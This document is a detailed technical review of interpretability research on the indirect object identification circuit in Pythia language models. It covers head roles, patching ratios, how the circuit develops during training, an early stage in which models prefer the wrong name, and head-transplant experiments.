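In the second round, the receivers were the name movers. To test for S-inhibition heads, the researchers removed a head's position signal but kept its signal for the identity of the name. The head counted only if the logit difference fell and the name movers attended less to the correct name and more to the repeated one. A head that sent only the name's identity would fail.

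In the third round, the receivers were the S-inhibition heads. The heads that contribute to them can be scattered through the model, so the researchers used a simpler selection rule. They accepted any contributing head with an above-average induction or duplicate token score, after checking its attention by eye. They measured both scores on sequences of tokens that repeat in full. The duplicate token score is the average attention from a token to its earlier copy, and the induction score is the average attention from a token to the one after that copy.

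Tigges and colleagues concede that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but argue that using the same ones at every checkpoint makes the checkpoints comparable. The 10% threshold for copying is low, since a head that promotes the name it attends to in only one case in eight would pass. The rules also differ between the main text and the appendix. In the main text, a head qualifies only if ablating it lowers the logit difference, which would rule out heads that work against the correct name. The appendix doesn't mention this condition, and the circuit includes such heads, so the appendix is probably more accurate.

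### How much of each step the known roles explain

A list of labelled heads could leave out most of what a model does. To check for this, the researchers divided the effect of the classified heads in each round by the effect of all heads in that round:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{classified}}|\Delta_h|}{\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{all}}|\Delta_h|}.$$

Here Δ*_h* is the change in the logit difference when the researchers patch head *h* through that round's receivers. This gives three ratios:

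- the effect of name movers and copy suppression heads, including negative name movers, on the logits
- the effect of S-inhibition heads on the name movers
- the effect of induction and duplicate token heads on the S-inhibition heads

Suppose, with invented numbers, that patching two name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.2 and 0.8. Patching a helpful copy suppression head lowers it by 0.6, and patching a harmful one raises it by 0.4. Ignoring signs, these four effects add up to 3.0 and those of the other 140 heads add up to 1.0, so the first ratio is 3.0 / 4.0, or 75%. Now suppose that a larger model has the same heads plus a new kind that GPT-2 small lacks, with a total effect of 3.0. The ratio falls to 3.0 / 7.0, or 43%. The drop shows that the old list of roles no longer covers most of the step, but it doesn't explain what the new heads do.

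Because the formula ignores signs, the effects of helpful and harmful heads can't cancel out. Small effects also add up in the denominator. In the example, the 140 other heads need an average effect of only 0.007 each to total 1.0. High ratios are therefore somewhat harder to reach in larger models, which have more heads.

Tigges and colleagues found ratios generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy suppression heads, in models from 160M to 2.8B parameters. The ratios stayed fairly level over training even though individual heads changed roles. The known roles therefore account for most of the effect in the last step in every model they tested, but unclassified heads may contribute nearly half in the other two steps.

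The third ratio is particularly hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how much of the effect heads selected for an unrelated property would account for. If a quarter of all heads had above-average scores and every head contributed equally, the ratio would be 25% even if repetition had nothing to do with the effect.

### The circuit in Pythia-160M

Tigges and colleagues drew the full circuit for Pythia-160M. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists the circuit's 14 heads by role and uses them to test how well an AI agent could explain what attention heads do.

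| Role | Heads in Pythia-160M | Number of heads in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.6 | 2 |
| Duplicate token | None | 3 |
| Induction | 4.6, 4.11, 5.0 | 4 |
| S-inhibition | 6.6, 7.2, 7.9 | 4 |
| Name mover | 8.2, 8.10, 9.4, 10.7 | 3 |
| Negative name mover | 9.1 | 2 |
| Copy suppression, lowers the correct name | 9.5 | Not a separate class |
| Copy suppression, lowers the repeated name | 8.9 | None |
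| Backup name mover | None listed | 8 |

In Pythia-160M, the circuit's steps come in the same order as in GPT-2 small, mostly about one layer earlier. For example, S-inhibition takes place in layers 6 and 7 instead of 7 and 8. As expected, the head numbers don't match. Head 10.7 is a name mover in Pythia-160M and a negative name mover in GPT-2 small, while head 4.11 is an induction head in Pythia-160M and a previous token head in GPT-2 small.

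Pythia-160M detects the repeated name without duplicate token heads, which the larger Pythia models and GPT-2 small do have. Tigges and colleagues reasonably treat this as a small difference, because duplicate token heads and induction heads provide the same information in GPT-2 small. Their rule for counting a head as a duplicate token head was very loose, so their finding that 160M has none is more secure than their finding that the larger models have them.

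They put more emphasis on a second difference, writing that copy suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small by lowering the correct name but help in Pythia by lowering the wrong one. Their explanation is that both names are already likely by the time these heads act, and the heads lower the one that has occurred more often. But in Pythia-160M, this fits only head 8.9. Head 9.5 lowers the correct name, and head 9.1 presumably does too, because it attends like a name mover and lowers the names it attends to. The claim that copy suppression helps therefore needs qualifying, at least for this size.

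Head 8.9 most closely resembles head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium. The two may also depend on similar inputs, because Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia's name movers use the output of the S-inhibition heads but its copy suppression heads do not. Pythia therefore seems to have a second route to the answer, like the one through head 19.1.

For *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues ran their own path patching on Pythia-160M and found evidence for one S-inhibition head, 6.6, which acts on a "mover head", 9.5. Tigges and colleagues had found three S-inhibition heads. Merullo and colleagues also found that the weights of induction head 4.11 connect strongly to the value input of 6.6, which supports the chain from induction to S-inhibition with a different kind of evidence.

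The two analyses conflict over head 9.5, which Tigges and colleagues classify as a copy suppression head that lowers the correct name's score. The labels may differ because a head that attends to the correct name has the attention pattern of a name mover whether it raises or lowers that name's score. It is harder to explain why an S-inhibition head acts on 9.5 in one analysis, while the copy suppression heads in the other do not use S-inhibition.

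### Checking the labels

Haklay and colleagues also questioned the label of head 2.6, the only previous token head in the circuit. Their AI agent did not consistently find the expected attention pattern, so they checked the head on 150 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text. The preceding token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head might still attend to the preceding token at the one position that matters for IOI, the token after S1. None of the three ratios includes previous token heads, so the conclusion about the later steps doesn't depend on this label. But the route into the induction heads is less certain than it appears in the circuit diagram.

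Haklay and colleagues then tested all the role groups at once by swapping weights between heads, since swapping the weights of two heads with the same function should barely change the model's predictions. For each pair, they swapped the query and key matrices, separately swapped the value and output matrices, and averaged the resulting changes into a distance between the two heads. They then used a silhouette score to compare distances within groups to those between groups. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean that heads are more similar to the rest of their own group than to other groups.

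The published groups scored 0.10 in Pythia-160M and 0.21 in GPT-2 small, while random groups scored −0.24 and −0.28. The roles in Pythia-160M are therefore more distinct than chance would produce, but less distinct than those in GPT-2 small. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because four of the Pythia groups contain a single head, and the usual convention gives such a head a score of zero. The other ten heads would average 0.14.

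Haklay and colleagues also had two AI-based systems propose their own groupings of the heads. For GPT-2 small, groupings closer to the published one tended to be more coherent under the swap test, with a rank correlation of 0.74. For Pythia-160M, the correlation was only 0.03, and one system's best grouping scored 0.15, higher than the published one. The heads in Pythia-160M may therefore fit GPT-2's roles less neatly than they appear to in the table.

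### Circuit size

Larger models also had larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues counted the attention heads and MLPs in each EAP-IG circuit, averaged the counts over training, and compared them with model size. The correlation was 0.72 for IOI, where Pythia-70M had the fewest components and Pythia-2.8B the most, and ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 for the study's three other tasks. They interpret the larger circuits as having more heads that share the same role, rather than more specialised heads. This agrees with the preliminary results for the mover heads of GPT-2 XL.

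The correlation of 0.72 is rough because the Pythia family has only six sizes from 70M to 2.8B. With six data points, it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The averages also include Pythia-70M, which never learned the task, and early checkpoints at which no model could do it. Tigges and colleagues say that circuits from such checkpoints are generally not meaningful. Averages taken only after each model had learned IOI would be a better test.

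### Is it the same algorithm?

The ratios are better evidence for a common algorithm than a list of matching heads, because they could have been low. A Pythia model would have left a large share unexplained if it had relied mainly on an unfamiliar kind of head, or if its S-inhibition heads had passed on only the name's identity and so failed the position test.

But the researchers looked for these roles because GPT-2 small had them, and a different algorithm built from the same kinds of heads could also produce high ratios. For example, the Colored Objects circuit that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium differs from the IOI circuit mainly in the middle step, so the first and third ratios could be high for both. The S-inhibition ratio is therefore the most informative about whether the algorithm is the same. For that ratio and one other, Tigges and colleagues claim only values generally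 above 50%.

The tests for copying, copy suppression and induction also measure what a head does outside IOI prompts. A head can pass one of these tests and still contribute to IOI in another way, as the induction heads in GPT-2 small appear to do. The ratios count only attention heads, so a larger model could do more of the processing in its MLPs without lowering any ratio.

A direct test would measure the faithfulness of the labelled heads alone, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues don't report this measurement. Their 80% threshold applies to the EAP-IG circuits, which also include MLPs and unlabelled heads.

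Name moving guided by S-inhibition probably recurs across these Pythia sizes, so it is unlikely to result from a peculiarity of OpenAI's training. The evidence for the complete circuit is weaker, and later ablation studies of Pythia 1B conflict with one another. The study also provides little evidence about how the 6.9B and 12B models perform the task, which it did not examine. They eventually reach the same performance, but they learn the task more slowly than the models from 410M to 2.8B.

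## When the heads appear during Pythia's training, and whether they stay

Wang et al. and Merullo et al. each analysed a fully trained model. Tigges et al. also followed the Pythia models during training. They found that the main types of head appeared within the first 3% of training, after a similar amount of text in models of different sizes. Individual heads later gained and lost roles, but the known roles together still accounted for about the same share of the behaviour. The evidence for this stability is better than the evidence about why the heads form when they do.

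### Steps and tokens

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained every Pythia model on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens per step. The full run of 143,000 steps used about 300 billion tokens. They saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 at steps 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 143,000.

| Step | Tokens seen | What happens around this point |
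|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.1 billion | Last of the closely spaced checkpoints |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | Induction heads appear soon afterwards; earliest name movers |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | Head 4.6 of Pythia-160M starts to copy names |
| 4,000 | 8.4 billion | Name movers have appeared in all the models tested |
| 14,000 | 29.4 billion | Head 4.6 stops copying names |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | End of training |

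Pythia's checkpoints are densest at the start of training, before any of the IOI heads have formed. After step 512, the next checkpoint is at step 1,000, and later ones are 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) apart. If one model formed its name movers just after step 1,000 and another just before step 2,000, they would first appear in the step 2,000 checkpoint for both models, although the second had needed almost twice as much training.

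### The order of events

In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name movers followed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and the models began to do IOI at the same time or slightly later. Copy suppression heads developed over the same period, but how quickly and how strongly varied between models.

Tigges and colleagues describe these times as similar across sizes. The times are similar relative to the whole run, but they range from 2 to 8 billion tokens, so one model could still need four times as much training as another. Tigges and colleagues also don't report when the S-inhibition heads form. These heads most clearly distinguish the IOI algorithm from simpler copying, so it would be useful to know whether they form before or after the name movers.

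The researchers' measurements may make the timing look neater than it is. At each checkpoint, they took the heads in the circuit they had found with EAP-IG, added up their scores for a given behaviour, then normalised the totals over training. A total can rise because one head gets better at copying or because more heads join the circuit. Normalising also makes it hard to compare strength between models. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the researchers write that they plotted only the top-scoring head, so it is unclear which version the published curves show.

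A bigger problem is that the measure counts only heads in the circuit. Before a model can do IOI, the circuit that EAP-IG finds is mostly arbitrary, as the researchers warn. A head that already copied names at that stage could be left out of the circuit and so score zero. It would then seem to appear just when the model learned the task, so the match in timing is partly built into the measure. Scoring every head in the model would avoid this.

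### The largest models are not the fastest

Once the models started to learn IOI, they generally kept improving or held steady. The speed of learning did not simply increase with size, however. The learning rate, which scales how far each training step moves the model's parameters, also differed between sizes:

| Pythia size | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁴) | Learning of IOI |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 10.0 | Does not learn the task |
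| 160M | 6.0 | Slower |
| 410M to 2.8B | 3.0 falling to 1.6 | Fastest |
| 6.9B and 12B | 1.2 | Slower, much like 160M |

Tigges and colleagues suggest that even large models can form the necessary heads only so quickly, and that this limits how quickly they can learn the task. This could explain why learning stops getting faster above 410M, but not why the two largest models are slower again. Without a circuit analysis of those two, nobody knows whether their name movers form late.

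The lower learning rate of the largest models is another possible reason they were slow. It can't be the whole explanation, because 160M was also slow and had a much higher rate. But greater size could speed up learning while a lower rate slows it down, which would explain why the mid-sized models were fastest.

The same levelling off occurs on tasks that have little to do with names. Tigges and colleagues re-examined results from the original Pythia training runs on four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering school science, everyday physics and ambiguous pronouns, and found that larger models again approached a maximum learning speed. Name movers are unlikely to limit how fast a model learns to answer science questions. Either each task has its own component that forms slowly, or something more general about the training limits the speed.

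### Heads that lose their role

The best-known example of turnover is head 4.6 in Pythia-160M. It began to score as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, with 90% of the training run still to come. Successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", also changed. They contribute to completing a plausible year. The main one, 5.9, lost its function towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 became stronger. The model's performance on indirect object identification and year completion did not fall when these heads changed.

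Head 4.6 may not ever have been a name mover in the full sense. The final circuit's S-inhibition heads are in layers 6 and 7, too late to affect a head in layer 4. Either the model had S-inhibition heads before layer 4 at the time, or 4.6 copied names without input from S-inhibition heads.

A simpler explanation is that head 4.6 might have been an induction head throughout training, copying names at first and later writing something else. Haklay and colleagues list it as an induction head in the final circuit. An induction head could also get a high copy score, because it copies the tokens it attends to and the score doesn't test whether a head attends to the correct name in an IOI prompt. Measuring its attention on IOI prompts at, say, 20 billion tokens would show which explanation is right.

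How performance survives such changes is also unclear. Wang and colleagues found that backup name movers in GPT-2 small take over when the regular ones are knocked out. Tigges and colleagues think it plausible that similar self-repair keeps Pythia's performance stable, but leave the question to future work. Backup heads respond within a single run of the model, with no change to its parameters, whereas turnover in training happens over thousands of updates. The two could still be connected. If other heads make up for a weakening name mover, the model's predictions barely get worse, so training does little to restore the head. Knocking out head 4.6 at a checkpoint where it still copied names would test this.

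### Why level ratios do not rule out every change

To test whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues tracked their three ratios, which measure what share of the effect of each step in the algorithm comes from heads with known roles. They calculated the ratios at every checkpoint of Pythia-160M and at about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models, starting when all the types of head were present. The ratios stayed roughly level, with no dramatic shift when individual heads changed roles.

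This is good evidence that no new kind of head took over much of the work. The researchers classified the heads again at each checkpoint, so one name mover could replace another without changing the ratio.

Two changes could still go unnoticed, because two of the ratios combine different roles. The first counts name movers together with copy suppression heads. A model could gradually switch from raising the correct name to lowering the wrong one, and this ratio would stay the same. The third counts induction heads together with duplicate token heads, so it wouldn't show a switch from one way of detecting the repeated name to the other. Publishing a separate curve for each role would show whether either switch happened, without new experiments. The ratios also leave out the period before all the roles were present, so they can't show whether the models first solved the task in some other way.

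### How much of the circuit changes

Tigges and colleagues also compared whole circuits between checkpoints, using the Jaccard similarity. This is the number of components that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

For example, if a circuit consists of heads 4.6, 6.6, 8.2 and 9.1 at one checkpoint, and 10.7 has replaced 4.6 at the next, the two circuits share three of the five distinct heads they contain between them. Their similarity is therefore 0.6, although three quarters of each circuit is unchanged. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no heads in common score 0.

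The researchers compared each circuit with those at earlier checkpoints and smoothed the similarity scores with a moving average that gives the newest value a weight of one half. A standard average of this kind would turn scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 into 0.9, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.825, which halves the drop and makes it last longer.

Larger models generally had higher similarity and fewer sharp drops. The circuits of the 70M and 160M models fluctuated most, although 70M never learned IOI, so we can learn little from its changes about how a working circuit develops. The researchers also compared each checkpoint's circuit with the final one. Components entered and left the circuit throughout training, but overall similarity slowly rose. Similarity rose more smoothly when they compared connections instead and gave the stronger ones more weight. This suggests that many of the components that came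 and went had only weak connections.

Larger models may settle on a solution more firmly, but there are at least two other possible explanations for their higher similarity scores. One is that larger Pythia models have larger circuits, so the same number of replacements lowers their scores less. Replacing one component in a circuit of 10 gives a similarity of 9/11, or 0.82, while replacing one in a circuit of 100 gives 99/101, or 0.98. The other is the learning rate, which was almost four times as high for 160M as for 2.8B. If each step moves the parameters further, more can change between two checkpoints.

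Some of the fluctuation may come from the circuit search rather than the models, because a small change in EAP-IG's ranking of the connections can move a component across the 80% cutoff. Repeating the search at one checkpoint with different sets of prompts would show how much the circuits vary when the model hasn't changed.

### Do the new heads cause the new ability?

Tigges and colleagues are "reasonably sure" that the heads are responsible for the improvement in performance. The heads appear when performance improves, and path patching shows that name movers and copy suppression heads account for most of the direct effect on the answer. A model could hardly use this circuit before those heads existed. But the name movers may not have been the last part to form. If the S-inhibition heads formed later, they would determine when the model learned the task.

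Many other things change in Pythia at about the same time. Trott's previous token heads appear at around step 1,000. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studied how well Pythia models separate the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". It compared the distances between a model's internal vectors for such words with human judgments of how related the meanings were. The match improved sharply at steps 1,000 and 2,000, which fall within or close to the period when the name movers form. So many abilities and heads appear together that almost any two would seem connected from their timing.

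Rivière and Trott therefore supplemented the timing evidence by ablating heads whose attention to the informative word ("marinated") rose along with performance. Ablation made performance worse, particularly in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters.

Olsson and colleagues changed when induction heads formed by altering the transformer's architecture, and the point at which the models became able to use earlier text shifted too. In small models, they also showed that knocking out the heads reduced this ability, though they describe their evidence for larger models as correlational. Tigges and colleagues report no comparable experiment for IOI. One such experiment would be to delay name movers during training, for example by penalising heads for copying names, and test whether the model's ability to do IOI is delayed by the same amount.

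### Why different sizes learn at the same time

Tigges and colleagues see their results as evidence for the quantization model of neural scaling, a theory that models learn separate skills one after another, starting with those the training text requires most often. All Pythia sizes trained on the same text, so under this theory they should learn each skill at about the same time. The theory also fits the order of events if, as seems likely, text that repeats an earlier phrase is more common than sentences that require a choice between two names.

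However, the researchers did not measure how often either kind of text occurs. The order could also come from dependencies within the circuit, since S-inhibition heads are of little use until other heads have detected the repeated name. The theory also doesn't obviously explain why 6.9B and 12B learn IOI more slowly than 410M.

The training setup offers a rival explanation, at least for induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models with many combinations of batch size and context size, meaning the number of tokens in each sequence. They added six Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B, for a total of 35. The number of steps before induction heads start to form was close to

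$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where *B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* is the context size. The formula doesn't include model size, because size made no significant difference. The uncertainty in their estimate would allow a model ten times larger to need about a third more steps or a quarter fewer.

For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. This is earlier than the 2 billion that Tigges and colleagues report, probably because Aoyama and colleagues date the heads from the start of their rise and count heads outside the circuit. With batches of 16 sequences, the formula gives about 1,800 steps but only 60 million tokens. The number of tokens at which induction heads form therefore depends on the batch size and is not fixed by transformers or English text. It is similar across Pythia sizes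 probably largely because the models share a batch size and a context size.

Aoyama and colleagues also varied how much of the training text contained repeated pairs of tokens. More repetition made induction heads form more abruptly, but did not significantly change when they started to form. This is weak evidence against a simple version of the frequency explanation. The correlation between repetition and starting point was −0.64, in the direction that explanation predicts, and may have missed significance (*p* = 0.12) because there were few runs. The heads did not form without some repetition. It is not known whether the same formula works for name movers.

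The order of the training text is another possible cause. All Pythia sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. This makes them easier to compare, because differences between sizes can't come from the data, but it could also produce similarities between them. If one stretch of the text happened to help name movers form, every model would have been trained on it at the same step. The 2.8B model may be an exception, since *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) reports a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the order of its data.

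Some evidence suggests that models trained on other text develop in similar ways. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares Pythia with other models, including versions of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium trained on a different collection of web text. However, it examines the words that models predict, not the heads that produce those predictions, and models can go through the same phases at different speeds.

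The Pythia family allows a more direct test, because Biderman and colleagues trained a second set of models on a version of the text with near-duplicates removed, using the same model sizes and batch size. If name movers appear at the same steps in both sets, the exact sequence of training text probably doesn't determine their timing. Batch size and learning rate would remain possible causes, and separating them would require training new models.

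## The early stage of training in which models prefer the wrong name

Before Pythia models learn to choose the correct name, they go through a stage of favouring the wrong one. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that at step 2,000, after 4.2 billion tokens, Pythia-160M scored the repeated name above the correct one on about two thirds of prompts. They argue that this happens because some heads already copy names from earlier in the sentence, while the head that will later lower the repeated name's score still does almost nothing. The causal evidence for this is good in three Pythia sizes, but the evidence in other models is much weaker.

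Tigges and colleagues described performance as generally non-decreasing once a model starts to learn a task. This can still be true if learning starts at the bottom of the dip, but their description leaves out the earlier decline.

### A preference between two unlikely words

Dahiya and Blondin measured forced-choice accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model scores the correct name higher than the repeated name. Guessing would give 50%. They call the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy the "floor" and the last checkpoint the "mature model".

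| Pythia size | Step of the floor | Accuracy at the floor | Logit difference at the floor | Logit difference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 2,000 | 31.7% | −0.753 | 3.790 |
| 410M | 2,000 | 29.3% | −0.702 | 3.093 |
| 1B | 1,000 | 36.3% | −0.543 | 3.226 |

At its lowest point, Pythia-160M consistently ranked the repeated name above the correct one, but it would rarely have written either. It gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and some other token was the most likely continuation on 98.7% of prompts.

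The model kept getting better at predicting text in general. Its language-model loss (lower is better) on a fixed sample from the Pile fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.96 at step 3,000, so the dip was not visible in the loss.

The dip doesn't depend on the usual templates. With new names and new templates, accuracy fell to 34.2% at its lowest. The researchers also wrote 34 sentences with more varied wording, and Pythia-160M got only one right at its lowest point. When they used two-token names and scored each name as a whole, accuracy was 7.5%.

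### The dip in retrained copies

Official Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at this stage, so the lowest point could be well before or after step 2,000. To see the dip in more detail, the researchers trained their own copy of Pythia-160M and saved it every 50 steps until step 3,000. The copy's lowest point was at step 2,850. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) state in its documentation, *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, that they trained it on the deduplicated Pile for only 10,000 steps, so its "mature" checkpoint has had about 7% of Pythia's normal training.

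Dahiya and Blondin also tested nine 160M runs from *PolyPythias*, a collection of 45 additional training runs of the smaller Pythia models. Three had a different random seed, three had only the order of the training text changed, and three had only the starting parameters changed. Accuracy fell below 50% in all nine, and its lowest point ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%, with a mean of 27.7%. The official model's dip is therefore fairly typical. Three runs of each kind are too few to show whether text order or starting parameters matter more for the depth of the dip.

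In these runs, the dip also occurs when the text order changes, so it doesn't depend on one unusual stretch of text. The official models couldn't be used to test this because they share the same text order. The researchers report how deep the dip was in each of the nine runs, but not the step at which it occurred, so the runs provide less evidence about timing.

### Disrupting the second mention

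To find out where in the sentence the wrong preference arises, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's internal state at individual tokens. For S2, they ran a second prompt that differed only in the name at that position, such as "Alice gave a drink to" in place of "John gave a drink to". They copied the residual stream at S2 in layers 3 to 5 of Pythia-160M from this run into the run on the original prompt, and let the rest of the model run as usual.

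At the lowest point, this replacement raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200, so the model slightly favoured the correct name. In the mature model, the same replacement lowered it from +3.790 to −0.333. The information at S2 therefore leads the model to favour the wrong name early in training, but the mature model needs it to favour the correct one.

The donor prompt also brings in a new name, "Alice", which might have caused part of the change. The researchers therefore repeated the test with random vectors of the same length, which carry no name. The results were almost the same. They then put random vectors at other positions:

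| Position and replacement | Change in logit difference at the floor | Change in the mature model |
|---|---|---|
| S2, from the donor prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| S2, random | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| S1, random | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| IO, random | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Token after S1, random | −0.815 | −4.450 |

Only the effect at S2 changes sign. The results at S1 and IO are as expected if the model copies names from those positions, because damaging a mention of a name makes that name harder to copy. At the floor, S2 behaves like S1, as another place to copy "John" from. By the end of training, the model also uses S2 to identify the name to rule out, which matters far more than copying from it.

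The handwritten sentences gave the same reversal at all three sizes. At 410M, for instance, replacing the state at S2 changed the logit difference by +0.344 at the floor and −3.899 at the end of training. The method replaces the whole state at S2, so it can't show which information there lowers the logit difference at the floor, or which heads use it.

### The early copying heads

The researchers looked for heads that push the model towards the repeated name at the floor. They replaced each head's output in turn and kept the heads whose replacement made the correct name more probable and raised its score relative to both the repeated name and a third, unrelated name. This left 21 of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M, 17 of 384 in Pythia-410M, and 22 of 128 in Pythia-1B.

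They then fixed these sets and replaced the heads' outputs at END with averages over prompts in which no name repeats. They evaluated the effect on names and templates not used to compute the averages. The logit difference rose by 0.804 at 160M, 0.285 at 410M and 0.381 at 1B, and by 0.180 in the retrained 160M model. Judging by the floor values in the first table, these gains would cancel all of the wrong preference at 160M, about 40% of it at 410M and about 70% at 1B. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but it suggests that something else contributes substantially to the wrong preference at 410M.

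The researchers had chosen the heads because replacing them helped, so some improvement on new prompts is unsurprising. They therefore compared the selected heads with 200 sets of other heads from the same layers that had similar attention and output. In the official 160M model, replacing the selected set improved the logit difference by 1.092 on the prompts for this test, while none of the other sets improved it by more than 0.056. In the retrained model, the selected set improved it by 0.319 and the best of the other sets by 0.316, so the choice of heads is much better supported in the official model.

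These results leave open whether the heads copy names or raise the repeated name's score in some other way. The best evidence for copying comes from Dahiya and Blondin, who left the prompt unchanged but replaced the value vectors that these heads read at S1 with those for another name. If the heads copy what they read there, they should now support the other name. In Pythia-160M, the repeated name's score fell by 2.03 and the substituted name's rose by 2.26. The repeated name's score also fell, and the substituted name's rose, in every other model tested.

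### Why copying favours the repeated name

A model that just copies names has more chances to copy "John", because "John" appears twice. Alternatively, the model might notice that the two mentions match and give the matching name an extra boost. The researchers separated these explanations by measuring a name's score when it occurred at both S1 and S2 ($z_{11}$), at only one of them ($z_{10}$ and $z_{01}$), or at neither ($z_{00}$), and computing

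$$I=z_{11}-z_{10}-z_{01}+z_{00}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is 10 with neither mention, 12 with either one, and 13 with both. Then *I* is 13 − 12 − 12 + 10 = −1. The second mention still raises the score, but by 1 instead of 2. An extra boost for matching names would make *I* positive. The measured *I* was negative in every model, for example −1.052 in Pythia-160M, which counts against such a boost.

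The second mention of the subject does matter, though. When the researchers replaced it with a third name, the original subject's score fell by 0.68 and the correct name's rose by 0.15. Accuracy rose from 30.9% to 50.4%, almost exactly what guessing would give. At this stage the model apparently has little basis for choosing between two names that each occur once, and repeating one makes the model favour it.

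### What becomes of the copying heads

Of the 14 heads that Haklay and colleagues list in the finished circuit of Pythia-160M, five are also in the early set of copying heads: name movers 8.2 and 10.7, induction heads 4.6 and 4.11, and S-inhibition head 6.6. By chance, about two would overlap. Dahiya and Blondin found that the early set became less harmful later in training, and in the official 160M model it eventually started to help. Training may have changed mainly the signals that direct the attention of heads such as 8.2.

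The early set also helps explain head 4.6, which starts to score as a name mover at about this stage of training and later stops. At the floor, 4.6 is one of the five heads whose direct effect on the answer most strongly favours the repeated name. It may well have been copying names, but at that checkpoint it was helping the wrong one. The copy score that Tigges and colleagues used could not have shown this, because it does not measure which name a head attends to.

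### A suppressing head that forms later

To find out what ends the dip, Dahiya and Blondin searched the mature models for the single head whose replacement did the most damage. In Pythia-160M, this was head 8.9. Tigges and colleagues had already classified 8.9 as a copy suppression head, which makes the repeated name a less likely prediction, so two different searches identified the same head and role. The corresponding heads are 12.12 at 410M and 11.0 at 1B.

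The researchers then followed head 8.9 backwards through training:

| Step | Attention from END to S2 | Direct effect on the repeated name's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.9% | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.220 |

Head 8.9 changed from nearly inactive to strongly active within 1,000 steps, just as the model recovered. In the 410M model, the attention of head 12.12 also jumped, from 6% at the floor to 72% at step 3,000, but it later fell to 34%. For the 1B model, the researchers measured attention only at the floor (1.4%) and at the end of training (52.7%), so the timing of the change is unknown.

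Replacing the suppressing head's output in the fully trained models lowered the logit difference from 3.790 to 1.131 at 160M, from 3.093 to 1.337 at 410M, and from 3.226 to 1.634 at 1B. The models still chose the correct name on 78%, 90% and 99% of prompts. Other parts of the circuit can therefore do the task without this head, at least in a fully trained model.

### Moving the trained head into the early model

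Much else changes between steps 2,000 and 3,000, so the close timing doesn't prove that head 8.9 caused the recovery. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin copied 8.9's parameters from the end of training into the same head of the step 2,000 model. They changed nothing else, so the transplanted head still received its input from the early model.

The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849. To express this as a share of the whole improvement during training, they divided it by the gap between the floor and the mature model:

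$$\frac{0.849-(-0.753)}{3.790-(-0.753)}=\frac{1.602}{4.543}=35.3\%.$$

| Pythia size | Logit difference after the transplant | Share of the gap closed | Accuracy after the transplant | Share closed by eight other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.849 | 35.3% | 68.7% | −4.7% |
| 410M | 1.876 | 67.9% | 89.3% | 10.7% |
| 1B | 0.984 | 40.5% | 81.0% | 5.9% |

The last column is a control in which the researchers transplanted eight randomly chosen heads at once. Transplanting the single suppressing head worked far better, so the improvement didn't come merely from using mature parameters. Amplifying the early version of the head didn't help much either. At 160M, multiplying its output by 16 raised the logit difference only to −0.535. Head 8.9 had to learn a different computation, including where to attend.

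At 410M, the researchers also transplanted the eight heads that most strongly write the correct name. Together with the suppressing head, these closed 88.1% of the gap. Nine of the model's 384 heads can therefore supply most of what it lacked at the floor.

It is less clear what the transplanted head responds to. It might use a signal in the early model that "John" has already occurred. But a copy suppression head attends to words that the model already predicts, and at the floor the repeated name is usually ahead of the correct one. The transplant could therefore work even if the early model had no usable signal about repetition. Testing the transplanted model on prompts without a repeated name would help decide between these explanations, because a head that relies only on what the model predicts should still suppress whichever name is ahead.

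### How the explanation changed

*Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier version of the work for an ICML 2026 workshop, focused more on detecting the repetition. Its abstract reports the dip in 15 training runs. It also describes a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. From the state at S2 in Pythia-160M, the probe predicted with 99% accuracy whether the name had occurred before, while the model's accuracy on the task was only 41%. The model seemed to have detected the duplicate without being able to suppress it.

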